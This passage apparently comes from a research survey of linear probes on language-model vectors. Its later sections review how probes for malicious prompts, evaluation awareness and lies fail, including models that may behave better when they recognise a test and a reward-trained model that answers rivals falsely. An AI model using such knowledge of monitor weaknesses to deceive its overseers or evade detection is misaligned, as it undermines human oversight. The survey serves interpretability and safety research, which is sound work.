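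Kwon tested whether the probe might be detecting instructions, since the messages that ask for criticism contain one ("Be blunt") and the others do not. In another version, both senders give an instruction, and the sender who wants recognition asks the reader to celebrate with them. The probe still did much better than the text baseline, although the baseline rose too. The table compares this test with Kwon's others.

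| What the probe distinguishes | Text baseline | Probe | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism, stated | 0.46–0.48 | 1.00 | 6 |
| The same, with an instruction in both | 0.69 | about 0.9–1.0 | 4 |
| Recognition or criticism, only implied | 0.65 | 0.87–0.95 | 6 |
| Wanting to be heard or wanting a solution, stated | 0.79 | 0.97–1.00 | 2 |
| Wanting support or wanting help, only implied | 0.57 | 0.71–0.86 | 6 |

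### Implied wishes and warmth

A sender who writes "I'd rather hear the flaws" states the wish outright, so understanding it requires little pragmatic inference. The tests with implied wishes test pragmatics more directly. In these, the sender mentions that the object is a birthday present for their mother, or that it is going in their portfolio, and the reader has to infer what kind of response they would like. The probe still scores 0.87 to 0.95, well above the text baseline's 0.65.

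But a birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probe could be detecting warmth. To test this, Kwon used both warm and neutral messages, some of each implying a wish for recognition and the rest a wish for criticism. A probe trained only on the warm messages can't use warmth to tell the wishes apart. If it also works on the neutral messages, it must have learned something other than warmth.

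Accuracy on the neutral messages was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Training on neutral messages and testing on warm ones gave 0.75 to 0.80. Warmth therefore can't explain the whole result, but the direction that separates the wishes changes with the tone of the message, especially in Llama. Kwon gives no text baseline for this test, so shared wording could account for some of the transfer.

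Kwon also reports a cosine similarity of 0.08 to 0.16 between the intent direction and the warmth direction. The two directions are therefore not the same, but the result shows little else, because unrelated directions often have similarities this low.

### How much can sixteen phrasings show?

The main experiment has 120 messages but only 16 openings, eight for each wish. The objects in the messages, such as a birdhouse or a short story, give no information about what the sender wants, so it is safer to count the openings as the examples. Random guessing would classify all 16 correctly about once in 65,000 tries, so the result at layer 24 is very unlikely to be luck. The result at layer 6 is less certain, because guessing would get at least 12 of 16 (75%) right about 4% of the time. The exact rise from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24 is therefore weak evidence about where the model computes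 the intent.

The range of intents is also narrow. Both contrasts, recognition versus criticism and support versus help, concern the kind of reply the sender wants. The usual classification of speech acts, which *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) summarizes, also includes statements of fact, expressions of feeling, promises and declarations. Kwon's results don't show whether vectors represent those other speech acts similarly.

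Kwon tried the probe on 23 messages that did not follow the templates, such as one from someone who was six months sober and wanted to tell somebody. The probe classified all of them correctly, which makes it less likely that it works only on the templates. But Kwon wrote these messages too, and real senders may be less clear about what they want or want both things at once. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that the vectors contain information about some of a sender's wishes that generalizes beyond the exact words.

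### A direction mixed with a habit

The models' replies did not always reflect this information. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B still offered unrequested feedback in 35% of its replies. Kwon tried to change this by *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's vectors while it writes.

Adding the difference-in-means direction from layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, tended to make the model offer more feedback instead of less. Kwon suggests that the direction was entangled with the model's tendency to offer feedback. The vectors of messages that ask for recognition also contain the model's preparation for its usual reply, and a difference in means includes everything that differs between the two groups on average. Adding the logistic regression's direction from layer 30 raised the share of replies without unrequested feedback from 65% to 98%.

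Kwon acknowledges changing the method and the layer at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. Another of Kwon's experiments suggests it may have been the layer, because steering at layer 24 left the share at 67% even though that experiment apparently used logistic-regression directions throughout. Entanglement is a plausible explanation for the failure, but testing it would require a difference-in-means direction from layer 30.

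As a side effect, steering with the successful direction cut feedback even when senders explicitly asked for criticism, from 77% of replies to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in another. Kwon argues that the direction still represents intent, because it is nearly perpendicular to one learned from whether replies contained feedback. But two perpendicular directions can have the same effect on later layers. The direction's effect was also only slightly larger than that of the most effective of 48 random directions (14 against 13 on a test with 24 messages in Qwen2.5-3B).

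### Does pragmatics rely on social reasoning?

People often work out what a speaker wants by reasoning about the speaker's beliefs and goals, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested whether language models use the same components for this as for pragmatics. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated with accuracy on pragmatic tasks at 0.68. This correlation could arise because some models are better in general, so the researchers also intervened on 20 of the models.

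They first looked for units, the individual numbers in a model's vectors, that respond differently to stories about beliefs than to similar stories without them. For example, they compared a condition in which a character is wrong about where his keys are with one in which a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both involve wrong information, but only the first involves someone's belief. They then zeroed the units with the largest differences, up to 1% of the total, and repeated the tests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units that showed almost no difference.

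Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, but only slightly more than removing the control units did. On the scale of the regression, accuracy on pragmatic tasks fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more than with the control. Accuracy on tests of grammar and literal inference did not clearly fall, but the effect on pragmatics was not clearly larger than the effect on those tests.

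The results also depended on which stories were used to select the units. Stories about false beliefs and economic games gave the predicted pattern, but stories about what a speaker meant, which are closest to pragmatics, did not. Removing some of the same units hurt the models' ability to track objects in a story about as much. Some of what theory of mind and pragmatics share may therefore be a more general skill, such as remembering who has what. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

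### Politeness, slang and rhetorical questions

A model's behaviour can be better or worse than a probe's score suggests. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, studied four features of Japanese in TinySwallow, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each feature has 56 items, and each item has two scenarios that call for different wording, such as addressing a client's senior manager and addressing a person of a different rank. Braun trained probes on the vector at the end of the scenario and measured how often the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario.

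| Feature | Probe accuracy | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| Honorific language | 0.96 | 93% |
| Indirect refusal | 0.95 | 43% |
| Who an omitted subject refers to | 0.48 | 77% |
| Verbs that mark who belongs to the speaker's group | 0.38 | 79% |

For the last two features, the model responded to the scenario even though the probe detected neither feature. Braun suggests that the model computes the contrast while generating text. The information could also be in the vectors of earlier words, which the model can still access through attention.

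Braun treats the high score for indirect refusal as an artefact, because the polite continuations differ in length from the others. The length difference could explain why the model's preferences rarely changed, but not the probe's score, because the probe uses the vector from before the continuation begins. Words in the scenarios are a more likely cause of that score, and they could also have helped the probe for honorific language. Braun's comparison with a random direction would not reveal this effect, but a text baseline could.

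In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) compared slang and literal uses of the same words in English, Hebrew and Russian, which removes the choice of word as a cue. For example, "fire" appeared in "That movie was straight fire" and in a sentence about a fire in London. They used a sparse autoencoder to split Gemma-2-9B's vectors for those words into features, and ranked the features by how much more often they were active for slang. At layer 20, ten features were in the top 100 for all three languages. When they shuffled the labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded 7.

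The two uses of "fire" differ in meaning as well as formality, since one is praise and the other refers to flames, so some of the shared features could represent praise or figurative language. Steering gives better evidence that the features relate to formality. Adding their average direction made the model's writing less formal in all nine languages tested, including six that weren't used to choose the features. Kialy and colleagues don't claim to have isolated register from meaning, and they doubt that a strict separation makes sense, because people express informality partly through what they choose to say.

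Probes for rhetorical questions can transfer to new data even when they rely on different cues. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*) learned one direction from Twitter data and another from Reddit data to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones. Each direction also worked on the other site's data, with an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8. But the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.4, and the texts ranked most rhetorical by each often overlapped little.

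Yao and colleagues read the Reddit texts that scored highest on each direction. Those that scored highest on the Reddit direction tended to be long arguments built around rhetorical questions. Those that scored highest on the Twitter direction tended to contain short, pointed questions, and the second-highest-scoring text contained genuine requests for clarification. The top 1% of texts averaged 189 tokens for the Reddit direction and 126 for the Twitter direction. Both directions are labelled "rhetorical", but each partly measures the form that questions take on its own site.

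A fair test for relations between sentences would use examples without a connective, such as "She stayed home. She was ill." *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) probes models for these relations, but it uses their attention scores instead of the token vectors, so it addresses a somewhat different question.

### What the text leaves open

Emphasis can change what a speaker conveys. "Could *you* close the window?" suggests that someone else has failed to do it, but ordinary spelling doesn't mark the emphasis. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured how much emphasis a model can recover from text. They used audiobook recordings in which software had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis.

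A linear probe on the vectors of Qwen3.8 27B predicted the level correctly for 66.7% of words. The same kind of probe on the model's starting vectors was right for 62.9%, so context added 3.8 percentage points. Always choosing a word's most common level gave 62.0%. A small network trained on whole sentences, with a random vector for each word and no language model, reached 66.6%.

The model's answers were less accurate than the probe's, at 58.6% without examples and 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt. As in Kwon's experiments, the vectors held some information that the answers did not reflect.

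Much of the remaining error is probably unavoidable. When two people read the same text aloud, their emphasis matched on only 63.8% of the words. A model given the recordings reached 84.7%, because the recordings contain information about the speakers' choices that the text lacks.

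## How does a direction learned for a concept pick up wording and format?

The two directions that Yao and colleagues learned for rhetorical questions each partly measured the style of one website. The same can happen with any concept, because a method for finding a direction receives only vectors and labels, and the labels don't specify which difference between the texts the researcher meant.

### A worked example

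Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $(c, 3s)$. The concept $c$ is 1 for requests and −1 for other texts, and the surface feature $s$ is 1 for texts that end in a question mark and −1 for the rest. The factor of 3 makes punctuation change the vector three times as much as the concept does. Half of the training texts are requests, and $c$ and $s$ agree in 80% of all training texts.

The average request has a first number of 1 and a second number of $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1.8$. The average of the other texts is $(-1, -1.8)$. The difference is $(2, 3.6)$, which points the same way as $(1, 1.8)$, so a text's score is

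$$(c, 3s)\cdot(1, 1.8) = c + 5.4s.$$

Since $c$ can only add or subtract 1, the sign of the score always follows $s$. "Close the window, please" scores −4.4 and "What time is it?" scores 4.4. The supposed request direction classifies texts by their question marks, even though the first number alone would have classified every text correctly. Its accuracy is therefore the rate at which $c$ and $s$ agree, which is 80% on the training data, 50% on a dataset where they agree half the time, and 20% on one where they agree less often still.

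More generally, if the surface feature has size $B$ and agrees with the concept in a share $p$ of the examples, the score is proportional to

$$c + B^2(2p-1)\,s.$$

A feature's size matters twice, because a larger feature gets a larger weight in the direction and is then multiplied by that weight. With $B = 3$, the surface feature determines the sign once agreement exceeds 56%, whereas with $B = 1$ the concept determines it at any agreement below 100%.

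The same direction looks better when measured by AUC, which is 0.96 on the training data and still 0.75 on the balanced data, where accuracy is no better than guessing. Among texts with the same punctuation, requests score 2 points higher than other texts, and this ranking raises the AUC. The direction does contain the concept, but punctuation has a much larger effect on the score.

### When logistic regression escapes, and when it doesn't

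With logistic regression, the 20% of texts where $c$ and $s$ disagree push the direction away from punctuation. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly and nothing penalizes large weights, the regression converges to the direction with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. In the worked example, this is $(1, 0)$, the pure concept. A boundary that ignores $s$ is at distance 1 from all four possible points, and tilting the direction toward $s$ brings the boundary closer to the points where $c$ and $s$ disagree.

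However, convergence is very slow. If the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent goes exactly in the difference-in-means direction, $(1, 1.8)$, and later steps gradually turn the weights toward $(1, 0)$. Stopping early therefore leaves some weight on punctuation, as does the penalty on large weights that many probes use.

Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the first number is $x_1 = c + \text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Some requests now look like other texts, and punctuation helps to classify them. With unlimited training data, logistic regression learns the score

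$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,x_1 + \ln\!\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)s.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ this is $0.5\,x_1 + 1.39\,s$, so punctuation usually decides the answer again. The table shows the accuracy of each classifier.

| Classifier | Training data (80% agreement) | Balanced data (50%) | Reversed data (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, no noise | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Logistic regression, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
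| Logistic regression, $\sigma = 2$ | 81% | 58% | 34% |
| First number alone, $\sigma = 2$ | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Using punctuation raises the regression's accuracy from 69% to 81%, the best possible on data like this, and accuracy would also be 81% on new texts from the same source. Relying on punctuation becomes a problem only when its relation to the concept changes.

Real classifiers can rely on a surface feature even when the concept is noiseless. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and added one number for a background colour. Although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes, the more often colour agreed with the label in training, the worse the classifiers did when that relation was reversed. A later paper,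 *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), summarizes their explanation that if the margin shrinks as examples are added, a maximum-margin classifier trained on finite data has to depend on the surface feature. Roughly, the classifier can use colour to fit most examples and its many other dimensions to fit the few exceptions.

Probes often have far more dimensions than training examples, so they can easily pick up features that merely accompany a concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts on an image model, with 100 images per concept. They then collected images that a probe had wrongly flagged, such as horseless images flagged as "horse", and trained a second probe to recognize those. The second probes were trained without any examples of the concept, but they detected it with 74% accuracy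 on average, against 81% for the originals. Backgrounds may not explain all of that accuracy, since a cow mistaken for a horse shares some of a horse's real features.

Logistic regression is not always safer than the difference in means. When a surface feature varies independently of the concept, it cancels out of the difference in means, which in that case is exactly $(1, 0)$ in the worked example. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case in which the difference in means finds the right direction but logistic regression does not, because the regression tilts away from an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with the concept's.

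### Harmless requests in a harmful form

*False Sense of Security* tested probes for malicious prompts on data much like the reversed data in the example. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of the prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had correctly classified at least 98.6% of the original prompts, but they recognized only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

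The first result is strong evidence that the probes relied on form. The recovery is harder to interpret, because a paraphrase makes a prompt less like the malicious training examples in many ways at once. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that adding an instruction to classify the input makes such probes transfer better, even if the instruction contains no words associated with attacks. But adding the instruction also changes the input's format, and the paper does not claim that its probes detect actual harmfulness.

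### Does the prompt look like a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters to safety researchers because a model that recognizes tests could behave better during tests than in real use. The usual probe learns to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered answer options.

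Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and context separately, using four sets of prompts:

- **Tests in benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks.
- **Real use in casual format:** the opening messages of conversations that people had with a chatbot, selected to match the benchmark questions in length.
- **Real use in benchmark format:** messages from the same conversations, which a language model had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems.
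- **Tests in casual format:** the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

A standard probe was trained only on the first two sets, where format and context always coincide, and a second probe was trained on all four sets. Both were logistic regressions on the last token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how many prompts each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

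| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format in all four rows, and its results barely changed between layers. Tone made almost no difference. When the language model rewrote the casual messages in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe labelled about 0% of them as tests. Early versions of the benchmark rewrites sometimes included an answer by accident, and removing those answers raised the share labelled as tests from 55–70% to 94–95%.

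However, the rewritten prompts are an imperfect test of awareness. Few users send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, so a model that can recognize tests could reasonably mistake these prompts for one. The experiment shows that the standard probe can't distinguish format from context, but it doesn't show that the model can't.

The second probe's success is also less clear than it looks in the table. It was trained on examples from all four sets, whereas the standard probe was trained on only two of them. Nothing in the first line of a MuTual dialogue shows that it comes from a test, so the second probe may have learned to recognize the datasets. Results on the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench support this suspicion. Their 920 prompts are all tests but look like ordinary requests, and both probes labelled all of them as real use. Training on all four sets removed most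 of the dependence on format, but it did not show that the probe had found evaluation awareness.

The wording of a prompt can change the learned direction even when the task stays the same. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting real use, wrapped the same tasks in each, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 pairs. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. The framings therefore share something, but most of each direction depends on their wording.

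The choice of framing could even reverse the relationship between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the framing. Four models are very few, but two other model families also gave correlations of both signs. The scoring data also had a format problem, since a classifier that only counted words could separate its tests from its real prompts with an AUC of 0.993.

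A later probe, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in the words that indicate a test or real use. Matching the prompts this way controls for format, but Noël's results suggest that the direction will still depend on those words.

### What else do lie probes detect?

A probe for lies can pick up more than layout. If the lies in its training data are also improbable, or go against the model's instructions, the probe may learn to detect those properties instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on three models. The models answered questions both as ordinary assistants and in the role of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the 1969 Moon landing was staged.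 The study counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an ordinary assistant.

In the original data, the true answer always follows an ordinary system prompt (the instruction that sets up a conversation) and the false one follows the character's. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the character. To prevent this, they also placed both answers after the character's prompt. Three further tests reverse the usual relation between truth and another property:

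- **Likelihood:** a quiz awards points for wrong answers, so after several rounds the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- **Belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the prompt lets it answer either way.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands square brackets, and the choice for 7 + 6 is between "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

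The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the published probes and a new one. A probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
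| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven of the eight published probes scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, and the eighth did badly elsewhere. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The drop can't be due to placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it, because the same probe scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt.

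The study attributes these failures to properties that happen to accompany truth in the probes' training data. This explanation fits the probes trained on instructions or conversations better than the one in the first row, which was trained on bare statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia". Those statements come with no instruction to follow or break, so compliance can't have varied with truth. More likely, the model represents false answers and rule-breaking answers in overlapping directions, perhaps because both are bad answers, so the probe would detect rule-breaking even though its training data contained none.

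Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on factual statements and on questions with a system prompt that requires the wrong answer, such as "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data included both answers, labelled as true or false. The researchers designed the probe with the three tests in mind, so its scores on the characters are better evidence than its scores on the tests. It scored at least 0.90 on the characters for all three models, although one published probe did slightly better on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the character's prompt. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.99 but scored only 0.17 on the characters, so there must be other confounds that the tests don't cover.

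Other papers report different shortcuts or try to remove them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts that, for some types of lie, includes replies the model did not write, so that a probe can't use the difference between the model's own text and other text. *Position* (2026) reports that published deception probes often raise false alarms when a model is sarcastic, translates a deceptive line or recites one as an actor.

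Some of these alarms are errors under one definition of the concept but not another. No single probe could satisfy both definitions, because *Position* also counts a model as honest when it states a falsehood while playing a medieval peasant, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answers as lies.

### When two labels always coincide

If $c$ and $s$ agree in every training text, the worked example contains only two points, $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both separate them perfectly, and so does every mixture of the two with positive weights. More examples would only repeat the same two points. Which direction a learning method finds therefore depends on the sizes of the features and the details of the method, not on which label the researcher meant.

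Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and studied it in a simple game. The system prompt gives the value of a secret flag, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer that the rules prescribe are always the same, so a "truth probe" trained on these conversations is identical to a "prescribed-answer probe". With rivals the two labels are opposites, and therefore

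$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned through rewards to answer every rival falsely. At its last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations, because its scores almost always matched the prescribed answer instead of the true one. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUC of 1.000 for truth on the same vectors, so the true value was still readable. This second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from including conversations in which the true and prescribed answers differ.

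Probes trained on data where the true answer is also the prescribed one don't always follow the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained two probes on ally conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, using differently worded instructions. When tested on one set of instructions, both probes were 100% accurate on new ally conversations, so more testing on allies could not have revealed a difference between them. But their AUCs for truth on the same set of rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

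Adding rival conversations separates truth from the prescribed answer, but the true value still matches the digit in the system prompt. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. In the reward-trained Gemma model, directions learned from both allies and rivals in the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, although newly trained probes reached 1.000. The original directions therefore captured something narrower than truth, possibly just the digit in the prompt.

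## Do truth directions track truth or the way statements are worded?

In Jayabahu's game, the model could find the true answer in the prompt. Most research on truth directions instead uses general knowledge, such as which country a city is in. On such short, clean statements, large models have a direction that separates true from false and carries over to new topics. Wording alone can't explain this. But the direction varies with the layer and the surrounding text, and in early layers it misclassifies sentences containing "not". Typos and translation also make true and false statements harder to separate.

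### Truth or probability?

Marks and Tegmark wrote most of their statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", to keep topic and sentence structure constant within each set. They took Llama-2's vectors from the end of each statement, because swapping those vectors between a true and a false statement changed whether the model then answered "TRUE". In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish words. In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

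True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a truth direction might only be tracking probability. In Llama-2-70B, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for the city statements and 0.95 for the Spanish ones. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes classified the Spanish statements well but did worse than chance on some sets where true statements are less probable than false ones. The vectors therefore contain information about truth that probability doesn't capture.

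A second experiment is less conclusive. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the vectors of false Spanish statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model treats false statements as true with the confidence it normally has in true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 when added and 0.97 when subtracted. But the direction learned from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability almost coincide for these Spanish statements, so the experiment can't fully separate them.

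### Why earlier probes failed on "not"

A few months earlier, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had tested an older type of truth probe on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probe was a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements about six topics, and Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it for a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. The table gives the rebuilt probe's accuracy on scientific facts.

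| Layer | Original facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

For the last column, the training data also included the original versions of the test sentences and 550 negated statements about companies. Even so, the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

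The scores below 50% are the most informative, because a probe that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time. These probes had learned something that stays the same when "not" is added to a sentence, even though this changes whether the sentence is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that searches, without labels, for a probe that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. At the last layer, the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. It gave sentences without a negation an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and its accuracy at telling true from false was 55%.

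A further objection is that researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, so a probe could learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" and still pass every test. Better data can't fully solve this problem. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit for their own statements, which are all simple and uncontroversial.

### One direction for truth, another for truth and polarity

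Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, use two directions to explain the failure on negated sentences. Along the general direction, $t_G$, true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain a negation. Along the second, $t_P$, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

A simplified version shows what this predicts. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the vector that depends on truth is then

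$$x = \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P.$$

This is $\tau(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $\tau(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, its score for a negated statement is

$$\tau(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

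The probe classifies negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, and swaps true and false if $t_P$ is longer. If the two vectors are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance.

Finding both directions requires statements of all four kinds. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes one difference-in-means direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones. Their sum points along $t_G$ and their difference along $t_P$.

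Bürger and colleagues used this idea to train a classifier on simple statements, then tested it on 52 scenarios in which a model had a reason to lie. They reported 93.8% accuracy in their conference talk. The figure in an earlier summary of *Truth is Universal* was 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. A reader of the summary asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of narrower features that would fail on, say, French text, and Bürger replied that they couldn't rule this out.

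### The balance changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues based their account on a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers onwards, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

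Poulis and colleagues also measured the share of the truth-related variance in the vectors that lies along each direction. At layer 7, it was about 0.38 for $t_P$ and 0.1 for $t_G$. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ had the larger share and $t_P$'s share was falling. This matches the formula, which predicts reversed answers as long as $t_P$ dominates. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B. The axis that separated true from false city statements and the axis that did so for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

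Poulis and colleagues conclude that the picture with two equal directions describes a transition inside the model, and that early-layer probes mainly capture polarity. The second part needs care. All the probe's training statements were affirmative, so detecting "not" could not have helped it. Four sentences show what $t_P$ responds to:

| Sentence | True? | Score along $t_P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | High |
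| Paris is not in France | No | High |
| Paris is in Australia | No | Low |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | Low |

The score is high whenever the named city is in the named country. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature of this kind. If that is right, the early-layer probe detects a fact that the model has retrieved but not yet combined with the rest of the sentence. This is not wording in the narrow sense, because nothing in the spelling of "Paris" links it to France.

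### Recall is easier than working out an answer

Other results from Poulis and colleagues also suggest that truth directions depend on recall. They used the same city facts in sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the model still encoded some information about truth, but not along the same direction. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little difference. With two cities, the model can check each one separately and doesn't need to count.

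Arithmetic gave a similar result. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred well to city statements at layer 25, with an average AUC of 0.96. But probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can recall the answer. But the harder statements were also longer, and the study didn't check whether the models could answer them. If a model can't count the German cities in one pass, its vectors don't contain the correct answer, so a probe can't find it.

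### What happens to misspelled and translated statements?

The tests so far train a probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained and tested new probes on each altered version of a dataset. A low score then means that the probe could not reliably separate true from false statements using the altered text's own vectors, because it was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on.

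They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four datasets. One was Azaria and Mitchell's set of simple statements. The others were the question sets MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, for which they joined each question to a correct or incorrect answer. They altered the texts in five ways:

- **Typos:** one to five random changes to individual characters.
- **Stray punctuation:** an extra symbol every 25 characters, or as often as every 5.
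- **Negation:** a grammatical negation of the statement, which reverses its truth.
- **Reordered clauses:** word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- **Translation:** machine translation into French and Spanish.

Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a non-linear probe with three hidden layers, and P(True), which prompts the model with the question of whether a statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. They used AUC to measure how well each method separated true statements from false ones.

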